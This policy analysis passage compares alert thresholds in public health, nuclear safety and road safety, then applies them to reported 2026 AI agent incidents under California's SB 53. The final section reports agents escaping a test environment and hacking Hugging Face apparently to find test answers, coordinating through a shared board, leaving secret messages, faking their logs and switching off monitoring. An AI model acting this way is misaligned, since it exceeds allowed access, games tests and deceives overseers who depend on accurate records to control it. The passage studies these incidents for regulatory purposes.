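False alarms also make people less likely to respond when a danger is real. The best measurements come from hospitals and clinics, where software warns doctors about drug interactions and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point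 increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, so number and repetition seem to matter more than familiarity. The study didn't assign alerts at random, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the effect.

A stricter cut-off can help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system with narrower criteria, which cut alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted more of those that remained.

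Fatigue can also lead to deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, by Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts sent to smartphones. An earlier version, *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, estimated that people's responses avoided 35% to 45% of casualties. Responses weakened as the war went on, and the researchers think that a sustained response could have avoided a further 8% to 15% of casualties in the later periods.

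In the worked example, the loose rule catches nine dangers and the strict rule six. The loose rule loses its advantage if fatigue makes people act on its alerts less than two-thirds as often as they would under the strict rule. The 30% drop that Ancker and colleagues measured for a single extra reminder would come close to erasing that advantage. But a doctor gets reminders in the middle of an appointment, while an AI office can employ people to read alerts all day. The hospital figures therefore probably overstate the problem for a well-staffed office. They are a better guide to what would happen if every hospital and power company received every alert.

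Roulston and Smith calculated how far fatigue should raise the cut-off. In one version of their model, protection costs almost nothing, so the standard rule is to warn at nearly any risk. If people respond less as the cut-off falls, the best cut-off rises to about 58%. However, when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the cut-off saves less than 5% of expected costs. AI catastrophes may well meet both conditions, which weakens the case for holding back warnings about them to preserve trust. Roulston and Smith assumed how people respond rather than measuring it, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

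### Better information

Tornado forecasters have reduced both errors at once. The share of tornadoes with an advance warning rose from 26% in 1986 to 72% in 2003, while false alarms became slightly less common. Brooks and Correia found that forecasters loosened their cut-off in the late 1990s but had also become better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones, most likely thanks to a new radar network. A similar improvement might let the imaginary AI office catch nine of the 10 dangers with only 50 false alarms, which would take a d′ of about 3.9.

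For AI, the nearest equivalents to radar are harder capability tests, access to developers' logs and reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. Such reports would add signals, but officials could also learn from them which warning signs tend to precede real harm.

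To choose a cut-off well, an office would also need records of the signals it dismissed. Glahn (2005) observed that the statistics on tornado warnings are incomplete because nobody knows how often forecasters correctly decided not to warn. Brooks and Correia had to assume that a tornado formed in one in ten of the situations forecasters considered. An AI office could avoid this gap by logging every signal from the start and checking later what happened after the ones it dismissed. It would also need to record when each harm began, when the developer noticed it and when the alert went out, as well as how often recipients acted and what losses each false alarm caused them. Even for tornadoes, Brooks and Correia knew of no estimates of the losses from the two kinds of error.

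With 10 real dangers a year, three years of such records would probably show whether a rule catches 60% of them or 90%. The records would be of very little use for a catastrophe that might happen once in a century, so the cut-off for that alert would still depend on how bad people think a miss would be and how much they trust the tests.

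## What public health, nuclear safety and road safety learned about alert thresholds

Public health agencies, nuclear regulators and road safety agencies have used alert thresholds for years. Some of their alerts looked excessive afterward and others came late, and some agencies have rewritten their rules as a result.

### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations are a treaty that requires countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks. They bind 196 countries, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*.

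Annex 2 of the treaty is a flowchart for deciding what to report. Countries must always report four diseases, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For anything else, including an event whose cause nobody knows yet, national officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
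- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yes answers make a report compulsory, which covers 11 of the 16 possible combinations of answers. (Cholera, Ebola and several other diseases always go through the four questions but aren't automatically reportable.)

Severity and breadth both count, but neither is enough alone. An outbreak of a familiar disease that kills dozens of people in one remote district might get only one yes. A country must report a new illness that is likely to cross a border, even if it has killed nobody. The third question is about the risk of spread, so the country must report the illness before it reaches the neighbours.

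Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations sets no minimum number of deaths. Officials consider whether the number of cases is large for that place, time and population, so they can report five cases of a rare disease but not 5,000 cases of ordinary flu. The drawback is that two countries may judge similar outbreaks differently.

National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent event. Under Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, in the amended text published by the Council of the European Union, they then have 24 hours to notify WHO of anything that "may constitute" an international emergency. WHO's director-general later decides whether it is one, with advice from an expert committee. A country can therefore report an event without claiming that it is an emergency, which keeps the consequences of a false alarm fairly minor.

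A similar flowchart could work for AI. If testers found that the imaginary System B could help someone make a new pathogen, officials could answer yes to the first two questions even though only 200 testers had used the model and it had harmed no one. A list of events that are always reportable would also be easy to write, and could include the theft of an advanced model's weights even if nobody is hurt.

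The comparison with public health is weaker here because governments mostly rely on AI developers to tell them about incidents, whereas a health ministry hears about outbreaks from its own hospitals and laboratories. AI also has no equivalent of WHO that could receive reports from nearly every country.

Countries have reasons not to report outbreaks, because a report can bring travel and trade restrictions. *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* notes that critics blamed WHO for responding late to COVID-19, and attributes the delay partly to China's initial reluctance to report. WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice the city's health authority had posted online. The regulations let WHO act on such unofficial information and ask the country to verify it, with a first reply due within 24 hours. Governments sharing AI alerts would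 need a similar power to act on unofficial information, or each side would learn only what the other chose to report.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

WHO's response to a new H1N1 influenza virus in 2009 shows what can happen when an alert measures only breadth. At the time, WHO had a scale of six pandemic phases, and the top three depended on how far a virus had spread between people:

| Phase | Condition | Date declared |
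|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spread between people is causing outbreaks in whole communities | 27 April 2009 |
| 5 | Such spread has reached at least two countries in one WHO region | 29 April 2009 |
| 6 | Community outbreaks have also begun in another WHO region | 11 June 2009 |

None of these conditions depends on how ill people become. When WHO declared phase 6, it described the pandemic as moderate and said that most patients recovered fully, often without treatment. But many governments had tied their plans to the phase number. Some had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6, however severe the pandemic was. France ordered 94 million doses, later cancelled about half of them, and vaccinated fewer than six million people.

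By August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths. A later study led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that between about 150,000 and 575,000 people had actually died in the first year. That is close to WHO's estimate for ordinary seasonal flu, although the victims in 2009 were much younger. Politicians in the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger, and journalists reported that some of its advisers had ties to drug companies. Critics also pointed out that WHO had removed a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website in May 2009, just before it declared a pandemic.

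An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, reviewed these events and published its report in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, and said the deleted phrase had never been part of the formal definition. But it criticised WHO for having no consistent measure of severity, for using a needlessly complicated set of phases, and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. The committee also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, which suggests that too much alarm was not the main problem in 2009.

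Whether phase 6 was a false alarm depends on what it was supposed to mean. It correctly indicated that a new virus was spreading in several regions, but treating it as a signal to buy vaccine for a whole country was expensive and, with hindsight, mostly unnecessary. Under the cost rule for errors, the same alert would have been much easier to justify if the automatic response had been less expensive.

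The case is a fairly direct argument against treating the number of AI users as an alarm. That number is even weaker evidence of danger than the infections WHO's phases tracked, because infections are already a form of harm.

### Severity measures and a new top tier

WHO separated the two questions in its later guidance. In 2013 it replaced the six phases with four broader ones and told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments. In 2017 it published a method for judging severity that separately rates how easily a virus spreads, how ill it makes people, and how far it strains health services and society. These ratings depend on data from patients, so they are always uncertain in the first weeks of an outbreak.

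WHO's members went further in amendments to the regulations, which they adopted on 1 June 2024. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries, though the United States rejected them. They add a "pandemic emergency" above the existing international emergency. To declare one, the director-general must find that an existing emergency comes from a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

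- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it has exceeded the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it has caused substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it needs rapid, coordinated international action across governments and societies.

All four conditions must hold, so wide spread is no longer enough for the highest alert. H1N1 would probably not have met the second condition by June 2009, since hospitals in most countries were coping. In late April, when early reports from Mexico suggested a high death rate, WHO could have argued that there was a "high risk" that hospitals would fail to cope. The "high risk" wording allows WHO to issue the highest alert before hospitals are overwhelmed, but it leaves room for the same arguments about evidence.

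When WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss COVID-19, it split over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. Some members wanted an intermediate alert, but the regulations offered only yes or no, and WHO didn't declare an emergency until 30 January. The 2024 amendments don't fix this problem, because they add a level above the emergency but none below it. The new level may matter more as a stronger warning than as a source of new powers, since Medicus Mundi Switzerland's summary of the amendments describes provisions on medicines and vaccines that apply to international emergencies "including pandemic emergencies".

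AI alerts could have the same problem if the only available warning is that a model has reached a critical level, because experts who are unsure may prefer to say nothing. With a lower tier that only told recipients to start preparing, experts could send an alert a week or a month earlier.

### Nuclear ratings and nuclear warnings

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, from minor anomalies at level 1 to major accidents at level 7. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced it in 1990 to help the public understand how serious an event is. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Ratings are based on the effects on people and the environment, the loss of control over radioactive material inside a plant, and the failure of safety measures.

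Events that harm nobody can score as high as 3. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. No radioactive material escaped, but the event scored 3 because so little protection remained. A comparable rule for AI would give a high rating to an incident in which a model disabled most of its safeguards, even if someone stopped it before it caused harm.

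The Fukushima accident shows that an official severity rating can remain too low for weeks. The earthquake and tsunami struck on 11 March 2011. Japan's nuclear regulator gave the accident a provisional rating of 4 the next day and raised it to 5 on 18 March. On 12 April, it raised the rating to 7, the same as Chernobyl. Each step on the scale represents a tenfold increase in severity, so an accident rated 7 is about 100 times as severe as one rated 5.

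The regulator first rated the damaged reactors separately and had poor data on how much radiation had escaped. By April it estimated that the release was equivalent to 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, and Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands. Most of that material had escaped in March. By 15 March, France's nuclear regulator had publicly described the accident as a Level 6, working from much less information.

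The late rating did not delay the evacuation. On the evening of 11 March, the government ordered people within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave. It extended the zone to 20 kilometres the next day, when the provisional rating was only 4. The IAEA also passed on information from Japanese authorities from the first day. The late rating probably harmed public trust most, since the jump to 7 made earlier official statements look too reassuring.

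Countries' duty to warn one another about nuclear accidents doesn't depend on an INES severity rating. They agreed to it in 1986, four years before INES existed. The Soviet Union had stayed silent about Chernobyl for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a country must notify the states that might be affected "forthwith" if a radioactive release has occurred or is likely, and could cross a border and affect safety in another country.

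AI laws could easily copy this separation. A developer would send a short notice as soon as it saw a plausible danger, and an expert body would rate the event later and revise the rating as evidence arrived. SB 53 combines the two steps, because the developer must decide that something is a "critical safety incident" before the 15-day period starts. If nuclear law had worked this way, a country might have waited to warn its neighbours until it had rated the accident's severity.

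INES itself would be harder to copy. Radioactive releases have a physical unit, and neighbouring countries can measure the fallout themselves, as Sweden did, but a stolen AI model emits nothing they could detect. AI also causes harms as different as deaths, fraud and discrimination, and ranking them on one scale would require a disputed moral judgment. Finally, the world has only a few hundred nuclear power reactors, all at known sites with licences and inspectors, while people can run a downloaded AI model almost anywhere.

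### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Road safety is the closest comparison because the products involved contain AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles since 2021. The current version of the rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible.

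| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after notice | A death; someone taken to hospital; a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck; an airbag deployed; a vehicle towed away | The same, except for vehicles towed away |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, and cheaper ones if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

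The rules cover crashes in which the system was switched on at some point in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash. An unverified allegation counts as notice. This avoids the disputes over causes that SB 53's wording is likely to cause. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

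NHTSA expects more reports about vehicles that drive themselves because no human is there to correct a mistake. The same reasoning would support a lower reporting threshold for AI agents than for chatbots whose answers a person can check before acting on them.

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Companies also tended to call NHTSA directly about particularly notable crashes. It makes sense to match a deadline to how fast the recipient will act, so a 24-hour deadline for AI reports is worthwhile only if someone is on duty to read them.

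The 2025 changes also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash, monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319.

### What happened to the number of reports

The number of Level 2 reports seems to have risen despite the narrower rule. An Associated Press review published by Carrier Management (2025) counted 1,040 Level 2 crashes in the 12 months before the change. NHTSA said that only 8% of reported crashes would have been excluded because a tow-away was the sole reason for reporting them. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year, more than three times the earlier count, and says this is consistent with what it has received under the new rule. One figure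 counts crashes and the other counts reports, but the new rule removed most duplicate reports, so duplicates are unlikely to explain the gap. NHTSA attributes part of its estimate to wider use of the technology.

The number of reports about automated driving systems has grown too. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, combined NHTSA's files from 2021 to August 2026 and counted 2,450 incidents after removing duplicates and crashes outside the study's scope. Only 828 of them happened between 2021 and 2024. NHTSA's forecast of 5,425 such reports a year still looks far too high, because there were 3,773 filings in the entire period, including revised versions of the same report.

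More crash reports might mean worse vehicles or just more of them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the counts aren't adjusted for miles driven, which companies don't have to disclose. When commenters asked for mileage, NHTSA refused, saying that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" and wasn't designed for comparing products. That choice is defensible for finding defects, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether the roads are getting safer. Jang cites research by Teoh and colleagues, who had mileage for Waymo's driverless cars and so could make a comparison with human drivers that raw crash counts don't allow. They found that the Waymo cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same places.

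According to MPR News (2025), the reports nevertheless helped regulators build the case for a recall of Tesla's Autopilot. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, described seeing "crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas". Any one of those crashes might have looked like the result of careless driving, so the pattern was more informative than the severity of any single crash.

### Triggers that measure the wrong thing

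Tesla accounted for 2,030 of the 2,359 Level 2 crashes (86%) recorded from July 2021 until the rules changed, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Revised Crash Reporting Rules Ease Burden on Tesla, Raise Safety Concerns*. Tesla's executives call the reporting requirement unfair because it makes the company look less safe than it is. They have a point, though it isn't a reason to stop the reports. NHTSA acknowledges that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain.

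The opposite case, in which a company fails to detect serious crashes, is more worrying. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Its cars were sending the company data on how the system performed, but Ford hadn't set up that data collection to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to identify crashes whenever they have the technical means.

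AI developers could be in the same position, since they store many conversations that nobody reads. A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident gives it some reason to avoid looking for incidents. An AI law could counter this by requiring reasonable monitoring, although constant surveillance of private conversations would have drawbacks that crash detection in a car doesn't.

Even an objective trigger can measure something other than harm. Towing, for example, can be a poor sign of how severe a crash was. Jang found 791 incidents in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though automated vehicles are disproportionately the stationary vehicle that another one hits. Jang attributes this to companies towing a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

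Jang counted 1,052 severe incidents when the definition included any significant injury, airbag deployment or tow. Excluding tows of the company's own car reduced the count to 384, so nearly two-thirds of the incidents had qualified as severe only because of those tows.

Injury thresholds can mislead too, because whether anyone is hurt depends partly on who happened to be present. About 52% of the driverless vehicles that crashed had no passengers. Among the more serious crashes Jang analysed, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty automated vehicle and 44% of those with an occupied one. Similarly, an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computers on a quiet night may injure nobody, but the same fault the next morning could kill a patient.

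The road comparison fails in a more basic way for AI catastrophes, which could harm many people at once. A car crash affects only a few people, so a regulator can learn from the first hundred crashes and prevent the next thousand. A chatbot's slow influence on someone also has no moment of impact, so it has no equivalent of the 30 seconds before a crash.

### Mandatory reports, voluntary reports and near misses

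NHTSA doesn't require reports of near misses because it thinks they would add to the burden on companies, but other industries have found ways to collect them. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed that AI policy combine three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have a channel of their own. CSET argued that each channel is inadequate alone, citing healthcare, where reliance on voluntary reports had left incidents unreported and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

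Wei and Heim tested such ideas against nine American industries in 2025: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory rules in these industries generally apply to severe harm, such as a death or serious injury. These rules can produce a lot of information. One analysis Wei and Heim cite estimated that medical device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main database.

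Companies also exploit vague rules and exemptions. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers once avoided handing over documents on safety defects by denying that the problems were defects, which may be why NHTSA now prefers triggers like an airbag deploying or a trip to hospital. AI developers will have an obvious reason to interpret broadly SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information.

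High thresholds exclude most of the events an industry could learn from. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that companies and employees who report their own near misses should not be punished, since nobody was hurt.

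Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting system. Since 1975, pilots and others have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator and removes identifying details from the reports. In most cases, the regulator can't use them to punish anyone. A rail system copied the design, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Confidentiality and a neutral host were evidently not enough without the industry's support.

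Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would cooperate as airlines do, because AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Their employees also lack the unions that help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. But a voluntary system for the most advanced models would need only a handful of developers to join, compared with hundreds of railroads. It would still miss incidents at the many businesses that build products on those models.

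Members of the public seldom report problems to a government. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told an authority. A reporting button inside a chatbot would probably collect far more reports than a government website, but the company would see them first, so it would need a duty to pass on the serious ones.

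Wei and Heim also warn against using one system both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who fear a fine often don't report their mistakes. The United States separates these jobs in transport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. CSET wants a similar independent agency for AI. The NTSB's investigation of the two BlueCruise crashes established why Ford's data had failed to reveal them.

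## Whether severity thresholds missed the AI agent incidents of 2026

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The New York and Illinois versions had not yet taken effect, so the attack was the first real test of the trigger that all three states share. The law covers developers like OpenAI, and the agents had acted against an outside company without anyone telling them to. California's emergency office still concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

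### The incidents

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. Some agents got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the test answers. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

The damage was small. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but the agents opened no customer content except five datasets.

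Other incidents had happened earlier, but the public learned of them later. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cases came from misconfigured tests going back to April. California has since sued OpenAI, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says that, according to the complaint, the company accessed non-public Australian government data in June. One of the sites involved was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

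| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI on 21 July | 3 and 8 days after the attack ended |
| An OpenAI agent at an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government heard on 10 September | 72 to 101 days |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | 91 to 120 days for an incident in April |
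| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Confirmation came in September | Three to five months |

The list isn't complete. Meta has also reported unauthorised access by its agents, and Mission Local mentions a May incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. The public learned of the May incident in September, from a Reuters investigation.

Reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so the delays in the table overstate how late a legally required report would have been. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face case, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. In the other three cases, the developer may not have noticed until weeks after the event.

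None of these incidents happened because a system had many users. The Hugging Face attack mainly involved an internal research model with reduced safeguards, which a threshold of millions of users would not have covered. A threshold based on the number of running agents would have come closer to catching it, but 1,200 agents is not unusual for a large test, and the count alone wouldn't have shown what they were doing.

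### SB 53's four clauses

Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 require harm. The clause on weight theft doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, since the agents opened datasets rather than a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the loss-of-control clause also requires a death or bodily injury. The catastrophe clause covers unsupervised cyberattacks, which fairly describes this one, but the attack came nowhere near the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

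The incidents involving the Medicare portal, Anthropic and Gemini fail the same three clauses because none is known to have injured anyone or caused losses close to that scale.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. It covers deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law exempts deception in a test designed to bring it out, but this test was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that agents cheating on a test don't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. But several hundred agents had jointly attacked a real company while some of the records of their activity were false, and a court might well find that enough to show that risk.

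The state ruled on the case before most of this evidence was public. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", and METR published its findings on 26 August. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the statement doesn't explain why the deception clause excludes this incident.

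A later discovery fits the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The exemption for tests would be difficult to invoke because the agents were being used for work. OpenAI may have reported them to the state, but such reports are confidential.

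Legislators were less satisfied than the emergency office. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in saying so, but Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI also thought SB 1047's mandatory audits could have helped prevent such incidents.

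Whether SB 53 missed the incidents depends on its purpose. If legislators wanted to hear only about deaths and disasters, the law worked, because there were none. However, the findings that AGORA reproduces also mention emerging dangers, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes the reporting system as meant for "severe or high-risk events". The Hugging Face attack wasn't severe, but it was certainly high-risk, so the threshold failed by that standard.

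### Would other rules have worked better?

New York's original RAISE Act would probably have covered all four cases, because it included autonomous behaviour even when it hurt nobody. The state replaced it with California's wording in March 2026, less than four months before the Hugging Face attack.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. It is unclear whether this rule covers a model that a company uses only internally. But a Commission official described an exception for models that escape testing and affect the EU market. That exception might apply, since many European companies use Hugging Face.

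The table below shows when each rule would have required a report, assuming the rule applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July. It includes a 48-hour deadline that California is considering.

| Rule | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 25 July |
| New York's original RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July |
| California's November proposal | 48 hours | 22 July |

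OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, earlier than any of these rules would have required. The announcement alone wouldn't have satisfied the code, which requires a report to the EU's AI Office. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

Deadlines could have made much more difference in the other cases. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident by 30 June, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 15 July, 57 days before the Australian government heard about it. A 48-hour limit would have brought the report forward by only another 13 days. If the other incidents were also discovered within the month they happened, the EU code's five-day limit would have required reports by 5 May for Anthropic's earliest incident and by 5 June for the Gemini and German website incidents. A wider trigger would therefore have brought reports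 forward by weeks or months, while a shorter deadline would have added less than two weeks to that.

Those gains depend on the report reaching someone who can use it. A report to California about the Medicare portal might not have reached the Australian government unless someone decided to pass it on.

### What came out without a legal duty

Defenders of a high threshold can point out that all of these incidents became public anyway. In the Hugging Face case, the public may have learned more from voluntary disclosure than it would have from a legally required report. Reports under SB 53 are short and confidential, whereas OpenAI published a long technical account and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, publish their own.

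But OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. According to Mission Local, they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The most important omission may be the activity in May. If it resembled what happened in July, a duty to report it within 15 days would have alerted the state about a month before the attack. But a report of minor activity might have meant little until July.

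Outside investigators also have a reason to be careful. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November is better evidence of what voluntary disclosure leaves out. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then, about a third.

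The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own account to the state, and it doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If other companies have similar unpublished lists, the case for relying on voluntary disclosure is weaker.

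Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, so breadth may matter more in court than it did under SB 53. California argues that unsafe tests put businesses, public institutions and internet users generally at risk. It will have to support that claim with incidents that each had only a few direct victims.

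The penalties could be low. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for one unreported incident under SB 53. Bonta also wants an injunction and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter far more to OpenAI.

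### California's plan for a lower threshold

Governor Newsom responded on 18 September with an executive order. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that he gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Among other things, he asked how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hacks. He also requested proposals for outside evaluators and for a "kill switch" to shut models down in an emergency, both of which were in a bill he vetoed in 2024.

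Newsom released the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it. The report recommends reporting more kinds of safety incident and cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. The deadline for imminent catastrophic risks would be 24 hours, according to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

A wider trigger matters more than a shorter deadline, but it is also harder to write. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan to "expand safety incident reporting" but doesn't list the events that would count. "Loss of control" could mean any action a developer didn't authorise, or only one that affects somebody outside the company. According to the state's complaint, an OpenAI agent got out of a training environment on 20 September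 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours. Nobody seems to have been harmed, so the narrower definition might not cover the incident. A regulator would probably still want to know about it, because controls that OpenAI had just tightened had failed.

The report connects incident reports to stronger state powers. If a company couldn't or wouldn't contain a dangerous model, the state could order it to shut the model down, and the order would stay in force during a court appeal, according to Al Bayan's summary. The state therefore has a reason to want reports within hours, since a shutdown order is of little use two weeks after an agent has escaped. The shutdown power could also make developers more reluctant to report borderline cases. Legislators could reduce that reluctance by making clear that reporting a contained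 incident doesn't lead to a shutdown.

The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, not automated discrimination or threats to children's mental health. The reporting system would therefore leave out the slow, widespread harms that worry supporters of breadth thresholds.

No bill to change the trigger had passed by early December 2026. Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He didn't name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also planned a second executive order so that agencies could start preparing for laws the legislature hadn't passed yet.

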